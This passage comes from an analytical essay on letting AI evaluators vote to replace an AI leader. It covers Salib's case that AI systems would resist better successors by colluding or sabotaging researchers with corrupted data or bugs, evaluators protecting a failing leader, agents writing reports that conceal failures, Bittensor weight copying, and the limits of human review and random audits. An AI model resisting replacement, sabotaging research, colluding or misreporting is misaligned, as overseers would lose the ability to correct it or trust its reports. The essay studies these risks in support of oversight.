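An unsound majority that arises by chance could become permanent. If each of the nine original seats has an independent 70 percent chance of going to a sound evaluator, sound evaluators start with a majority about 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent of cases, the unsound majority appoints its own successors and the mistake is never corrected, unlike a mistake in an ordinary vote on a leader, which the evaluators can correct the following week.

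A 70 percent threshold would stop a faction of five, because replacing one of the nine members would then take seven votes. It wouldn't stop a faction that already had seven seats, which could take the other two in two rounds. It would also let any three members block every replacement, including a badly needed one. The loop keeps running in each of these cases, but somebody outside the nine has to fill at least some of the seats to protect its competence and purpose.

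### Would the evaluators accept a better successor?

A loop that never installs anything better than its current members will fall behind as AI improves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a reason to expect the members to reject better systems. He argues that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons that it threatens people. It may pursue different goals, compete for the same resources and be too powerful to stop.

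Training the new system on the same objective would not necessarily give it the same values. In Salib's example, people reward an AI for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal into that shape. It then trains an improved version with the same reward, which discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the original it is a dangerous failure because it diverts metal away from bending. Even exact copies can be rivals if each cares only about the metal it bends itself.

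Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. Most people understand the danger from films, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI systems of roughly human ability would prefer to pause until they can align their successors.

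He also argues that AI systems could resist improvement collectively. People find it hard to stop an arms race because each side fears that the other will continue. AI systems might avoid this problem by showing one another their code, or by predicting a partner's choice because the partner is an exact copy. There would also be very few of them at first, which would make agreement easier. Since people tend to stop running old models once better ones are available, the systems might also sabotage human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs.

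Salib sees this as mostly good news because a pause would give people time to solve alignment, but it would be bad for the company. Its evaluators could keep choosing familiar leaders. The loop would then keep running, and might keep its purpose, while its competence fell further behind what was available. The means of cooperation Salib describes would also make it easier for evaluators to collude.

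One objection is that an AI that modifies itself has no separate successor to fear. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, petersalib replied that the modified system might still have different goals and would then want to keep them. Another objection is that AI systems may find alignment easier than people do. Salib accepts that an AI might gladly accept being replaced by a successor that fully shared its priorities, but he doubts this would be easy to achieve, because an AI's learned goals are as hard for the AI to read as for people.

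The most important objection for present systems is that they may not have stable goals to defend. A forum commenter doubts that language models will generally be able to recognise that they cannot align their successors. Claude already does a large share of Anthropic's AI research, which would be surprising if capable models were refusing to help build better ones. However, it works under people's direction, so this is weak evidence of how it would vote if nobody could overrule it. Salib concedes that cooperation might break down as people build more systems capable of self-improvement.

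Evaluators could reject a better successor because they misjudge it, even if they aren't trying to avoid being replaced. The judge tested by Kim and colleagues underrated more accurate models, and a panel with the same bias would vote against an improvement. The company can test for this bias by giving the evaluators work from a candidate that has already proved better on tasks with known answers, and seeing whether they prefer it.

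### Bittensor, a working relative

None of the arguments so far has a long record behind it. The closest is the record of Bittensor, a network whose participants earn a digital currency called TAO for producing or evaluating the work of AI models. It is divided into subnets, each a market for one kind of task, such as answering prompts or translating text. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. Software turns the scores into payments and automatically replaces low scorers when newcomers need their places. New participants are protected from replacement for a period. An older page, Bittensor's *Subnet Hyperparameters*, lists that period as 7,200 blocks, or about a day, for one subnet.

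The network shows what happens over several years when software scores other software and the scores determine who gets paid and who stays. It is not an example of AI systems governing one another, because it has no leader and its miners and validators are programs that people or companies choose to run.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how the network combines validators' scores for miners. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of currency committed to it. For each miner, the software finds the highest score backed by validators who together hold at least half of the total stake, and lowers any higher score to that level.

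For example, suppose four validators hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Validators with only 30 percent of the stake gave at least 0.5, but validators with 60 percent gave at least 0.3. The limit is therefore 0.3, and the software reduces the two highest scores to 0.3. The miner's combined score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.26. Without the limit, it would have been 0.36.

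Cutting scores down to the consensus stops a small group from inflating a friend's score. Validators earn more over time if their scores stay close to the consensus, and lose income if their scores exceed it. Bittensor claims the system can resist dishonest participants, but only when honest validators hold a majority of the stake. If dishonest validators hold the majority, the same rule cuts the honest validators' scores down to theirs.

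### Paying evaluators to agree

Rewarding agreement created a problem that the company could easily repeat. Evaluating miners took a lot of work, but other validators' scores were public, so a validator could skip the evaluation, calculate the consensus from those scores and submit it. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers earned more per unit of stake than any single honest validator. This is because a copier aims for the consensus, while an honest validator sometimes departs from it even when it is right. Bittensor warns that bad miners can then survive longer and good new ones take longer to gain recognition.

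*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, shows mathematically that under simplified conditions a validator earns the most in a single round by matching the consensus exactly. The paper proposes that validators submit sealed scores and reveal them later, so that copiers have only old scores to work from.

Hiding the scores helps more when the right answer changes quickly. If the best scores switch at random between two patterns, an old copy is wrong half the time, and honest work pays as long as it costs less than the copier loses on average. If the scores hardly change, an old copy is almost as good as a new evaluation, and Bittensor accepts that hiding the scores cannot prevent copying. Opentensor also limits the sealed method to tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as weather forecasting. For tasks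 like summarising text, it proposes a different payment rule.

A leader's quality usually changes slowly, so the company's weekly vote is the sort of task that rewards copying. An evaluator rewarded for agreement could vote to keep the leader every Friday and be right for months. It would be wrong in the week the leader first failed, when the company most needed somebody to read the file.

### Measuring the network

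Independent measurements suggest that money has mattered more than performance. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets, the accounts that hold the currency, across all 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could together control a majority of the stake.

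Among validators, the correlation of reward with stake was mostly between 0.80 and 0.95, and with performance about 0.50. Among miners, the correlation of reward with performance was only 0.10 to 0.30. If votes in the earlier example of four systems had a correlation of 0.2 with quality, and the numbers of copies varied as much as they did there, average quality would rise by about 0.3 points instead of 1.5.

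These figures call for some caution, partly because Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs its own decentralised AI platform. They measure performance by the validators' own scores and agreement, so they do not compare the rewards with an outside standard of quality. Wallets are also an imperfect guide to control, because one person can own several and a validator can hold stake on behalf of many people. Concentration was lower in older and larger subnets, which counts in the network's favour. The data end on February 12, 2025, the day before a major rule change, so they may not describe the present network.

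Bittensor has kept running, but the evidence on its competence is mixed. People set its purpose. The creator of a subnet decides what work miners should do and how validators should judge it, and receives 18 percent of the subnet's payments. Other people choose which validators to back with their own currency. Bittensor makes subnet owners responsible for making copying unprofitable, and advises them to choose tasks on which miners must keep improving. When copiers began to out-earn honest validators, the scoring loop kept rewarding them until people changed the rules.

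## What human review adds and what is lost without it

People could change Bittensor's payment rules because they were outside the scoring loop. When a vote takes effect automatically, nobody at the company is in that position. Without human review, mistakes can go unexplained, unchallenged or uncorrected. But a reviewer helps only by noticing what the evaluators missed, and experiments suggest that people often fail to do so.

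### The gaps

Without human review, nobody outside the loop checks what counts as good leadership. Suppose the leader starts cancelling difficult orders so that it can report finishing almost all the rest. The evaluators reward the high completion rate, and each successor copies the method. Scores keep rising even though customers are leaving over the cancelled orders. A manager who hears from those customers can learn why they left, which the weekly file doesn't show.

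Nobody is answerable for a wrong removal either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for human control of an automated system: the system responds to a person's reasons, and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understood and could influence it. The engineer who wrote the company's voting software could explain the counting rule, but not why four evaluators voted against the leader that Friday. The company may still be liable for any damage, which gives it a reason to design the loop carefully, but nobody can account for the decision itself.

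The lack of an appeal matters mainly because of the people the decision affects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether people subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it, not only whether the person using the AI system exercises sound judgement. A supplier might be able to prove that it, not the leader, caused a late delivery. If it can send the proof only to the same seven evaluators, they may well repeat a mistake they share.

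A self-executing vote also allows no pause before an irreversible act. In Emergence World, a successful vote could delete an agent, which Akkil and colleagues class as irreversible. If the company's software attached the wrong week's file to the ballot, a person could quickly spot the wrong date, but the vote might already have deleted the leader.

Finally, the evaluators might be the only readers of the records. Even a complete log can be too long for anyone to read without an AI system's summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour or wrote reports that concealed failures. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that when the overseer is part of the system it oversees, failures tend to surface only through lawsuits, subpoenas, security breaches or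 journalism, often weeks or months later.

### The case against relying on people

Akkil and colleagues argue that human review of every agent action is "structurally infeasible" for a large population of agents. Companies use agents because agents work faster than people, and waiting for human approval loses that speed. As alternatives, they list software that blocks forbidden actions, automated review, and self-government by the agents. They consider each plausible but say none has been tested over long periods.

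This is a good argument against continuous review, but not against reviewing one vote a week.

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. The reports cover only failures, so they don't measure how often approval requests prevented damage.

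Sending a reviewer more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. With 500, the routine cases use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this overload can go unnoticed long before it lets a particular failure through. Reviewers also disagree about what is dangerous. When several people labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

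However, people can check fewer actions without overseeing less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of checking each step.

Reviewers can also get worse at reviewing over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI system becomes more accurate, so a better system can lead to worse joint results. A manager who has approved 40 sound verdicts in a row has little reason to read the next file closely.

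### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment most similar to choosing a leader. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans. Each participant saw 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from an AI that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

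Participants chose between two applicants and evidently overrode the AI's advice often, but they were no more likely to override the discriminatory AI than the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues found that they followed each in 55 percent of cases. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, which the company could give its manager in writing. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

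People catch mistakes much more often when the mistakes are visible on the page. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's supposed answers themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help, but the bonus was small. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

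This is an awkward result for the company, which needs a person mainly for the questions that a program cannot settle.

People can also miss a fault in work that has passed a test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have revealed much.

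Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although each group had only six or seven people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. A recent visible failure may also have made them more alert. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that result holds in larger samples, occasional visible failures would not keep a manager alert for long.

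Human review can make the result worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, along with access to an OpenAI model from 2023. The model's answers were right 75 percent of the time. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before consulting it and 71 percent afterwards, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on questions that the model got wrong, but not clearly better overall.

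Experts are less likely to defer to AI advice, but they sometimes do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI advice and switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

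None of these experiments tested how people review a vote by AI systems. Reviewers might find a vote harder to reject than a single recommendation, because seven evaluators can look like seven independent opinions even when they provide only as much information as one or two.

### What an independent reviewer is worth

A reviewer can help even if she is no more accurate than the evaluators. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the evaluators are each right 70 percent of the time but share a single verdict half the time. The company requires a manager to approve every removal. She is also right 70 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The chance of wrongly removing a good leader falls from 0.213 to 0.213 × 0.3, or 0.064.

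The benefit of review shrinks if the reviewer approves some removals without looking. If she does this for half of all removals and judges the rest herself, she approves a wrong removal with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65.

| Rule | Bad leader goes | Good leader goes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 votes, no review | 0.787 | 0.213 |
| 5 of 7 votes, no review | 0.674 | 0.164 |
| 4 of 7 votes, manager judges every removal | 0.551 | 0.064 |
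| 4 of 7 votes, manager defers half the time | 0.669 | 0.138 |

A manager who judges every removal protects good leaders far better than a fifth vote does, but she also keeps bad ones somewhat longer. A manager who defers to the evaluators half the time is only slightly more useful than the fifth vote. A manager helps because she makes different mistakes from the evaluators, and she loses that advantage if she starts from their conclusion.

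The company can protect that independence with fairly little effort. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. The manager could therefore read the evidence and write down a provisional view before she sees the tally. Recchia and colleagues' result is a reason to give her the best case for keeping the leader as well as the case for removal. She also needs some evidence that no evaluator has summarised, such as customer complaints or a few raw transcripts.

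### Between full review and none

Companies already use partial review for single actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents software can ask a user to confirm a proposed action, or hand control to an operator who changes the details first. Other designs have people review an agent's plan in advance or have the agent flag irreversible steps. The company could treat removals the same way, letting software revoke the leader's keys but requiring a person to authorise deletion.

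There is little direct evidence on how partial review would work for votes among AI systems, but each design has a fairly clear purpose.

| Design | Gap it closes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of removals only | Someone answers for each removal | Evaluators keep a bad leader |
| Delay with a veto | There is time to stop an irreversible act or hear an appeal | Nobody looks before the deadline |
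| Random audits | Somebody outside the loop reads the records | Bad decisions fall outside the sample |
| Evaluators chosen by people | People influence what counts as good leadership | The chosen evaluators share a blind spot |
| Fixed terms for leaders | A bad choice expires without a removal vote | Damage occurs before the term ends |
| Restorable copies | An appeal can bring back a removed leader | Harm done in the meantime remains |

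Approving only removals saves the manager effort, since she has nothing to review in weeks when the leader stays. But she can then catch only mistaken removals. If evaluators protect a failing leader, as in the peer-preservation experiments, she gets no removal to review and the leader stays.

A delay should apply only to the permanent steps, and the leader's powers should be suspended before it starts. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Extending the suspension until somebody does is safer than deleting the leader by default, though orders may pile up under a temporary deputy.

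When people choose the evaluators, the voting systems cannot appoint their own successors. Choosing evaluators also takes much less time than reviewing their verdicts. People can test candidates on invented files with known faults, but they cannot easily test for faults they would miss themselves, so some of their blind spots carry over into the selection process.

Fixed terms are most useful when colluding evaluators protect a bad leader. If three of seven evaluators collude and removal takes five votes, a bad leader could stay forever. If every leader's term instead ends after 13 weeks and renewal takes five votes, the colluders need two of the four honest evaluators to make a mistake. This happens with probability 0.348, so the bad leader leaves with probability 0.652. However, even without collusion, seven independent evaluators would renew a good leader with probability only 0.647. Letting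 a person decide on renewals might avoid losing good leaders this way, and would require only four decisions a year.

Keeping a copy of every removed leader costs little compared with the other designs, but restoring the model alone does not fully reverse the removal. The company also has to save the leader's memory, instructions and permissions, and a restored leader will return to contracts and budgets that its successor has changed. A copy of a dangerous leader is also dangerous, so nobody inside the loop should be able to start it.

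### What random audits can miss

Suppose people review a random 5 percent of the leader's decisions. Each bad decision escapes review with probability 0.95. If the leader makes 20 bad decisions, the chance that all of them escape is

0.95²⁰ = 0.358

That assumes reviewers recognise every bad decision they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of detecting any one bad decision is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, and all 20 go undetected with probability

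0.975²⁰ = 0.603

If reviewers did no better than Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did with hidden defects, the chance of missing everything would be about 67 percent. To lower that to 5 percent, perfect reviewers would have to check about 14 percent of decisions, and reviewers who recognise half would have to check about 28 percent.

These figures also assume that reviewers miss bad decisions at random. A reviewer might instead recognise overspending but not subtly slanted reports. If there is a 50 percent chance that all 20 bad decisions are of a kind that reviewers never recognise, the chance of missing all 20 at a 5 percent audit rate is 0.5 × 0.358 + 0.5, or 0.679. Auditing every decision would only lower it to 0.5, because the remaining risk comes from what the reviewers can't recognise, and reducing that risk requires a different reviewer.

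Sampling makes sense for the leader's daily decisions. In a week with 212 approved purchases, a 5 percent audit covers about 11, which a manager can examine properly, and a single bad one can prompt her to look at the rest. For the weekly votes, a 5 percent sample would cover only two or three of the 52 held each year, so it makes more sense for the company to review them all. Any sample has to be drawn after the decisions are made, by software that neither the leader nor the evaluators control. Otherwise they could behave well only when they expect an audit.

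### Must the judge be separate from the judged?

The arguments for human review so far have been about practical gaps. Sawaf makes a philosophical argument that a judge must be separate from what it judges, however good the judge is. Sawaf criticizes AI companies that govern their own models, but the reasoning applies equally to AI systems that govern themselves.

Sawaf argues that governance, by definition, requires authority that does not come from the party being judged, as in refereeing, auditing and licensing. On this view, a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all. Sawaf also argues that if a system checks its own conduct and its standards drift, the check drifts too. Self-evaluation is reliable only if the evaluator is trivially independent of what it measures, like a thermostat measuring a room, or if its failures are independent of the system's failures.

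Sawaf argues that a very capable internal judge does not solve the problem, because capability does not make a judge legitimate. An excellent auditor on a firm's payroll cannot give the firm an independent audit. Sawaf points to courts, company auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators as institutions that learned, often after failures, to keep judges separate from those they judge.

The argument about meaning is limited because it settles only what to call an arrangement, not how well it works. Sawaf says that a system that caught all its own harmful responses would still lack governance. Many people would be happy to have such a system whatever it was called, but they would need some way of knowing that it caught them all. The argument about knowledge is therefore stronger, though independence is a matter of degree and partial independence still has some value.

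A second AI system could satisfy much of what Sawaf requires. Sawaf proposes a "layer of intelligence" that judges what passes between an AI system and its users, at the speed of the system. The proposal doesn't require this layer to be human, but the layer must come from outside the operator, answer to a different authority, apply public rules, and make decisions that others can inspect.

The company's seven evaluators would fail this test because the company hosts them, and a leader that can edit their instructions partly controls its own judges. Evaluators run by an outside body would come closer, but Kim and colleagues found that models from separate companies can still share errors. A second AI system therefore has to be outside the control of the judged system and its owner, and it has to make different mistakes. An organisation chart may be enough to check who controls it, but checking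 for shared mistakes requires measuring the errors of both systems.

Somebody also has to check the second system's decisions, and if a third AI system does this, somebody has to check the third. Adding people does not automatically solve this problem, since a person who reads only an AI system's summary inherits its mistakes. But people can hold office, give evidence and face penalties under rules that none of these AI systems wrote.

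### Who decides at AI companies today

AI companies, not their models, decide which models to release or withdraw. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out what each company will do when a model's capabilities become dangerous. Sawaf notes that under both policies the company sets the thresholds, runs the evaluations and decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. People still review the models under these policies, but they have little independence because they work for the company that profits from the model.

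AI systems supply some of the evidence. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic use language models to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their written reasoning and spot attempted misuse. Anthropic has also built agents that design tests for new models and investigate them, though these agents have many limitations. These uses don't give an AI system a vote on a release, but its evaluation can heavily influence the decision if nobody has time to repeat the work. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public test for whether a model can be trusted to do safety research independently.

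In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could have the access that outside regulators lack and the independence that employees lack. Their effect will depend on whether the company can dismiss them, whether they can publish unwelcome findings, and whether they can delay a release or only advise against it.

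### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and intervene or stop the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into practical questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can change a ranking outside predefined exceptions.

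The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used to recruit staff or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A leader that orders supplies and assigns work to software agents would probably not be covered unless it also had a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. If it were covered, the company would need someone who understands the system's limits, which is difficult if a vote can install a different system every Friday.

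These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. That right protects a job applicant whom the leader rejects, but it does not apply when the evaluators remove a leader.
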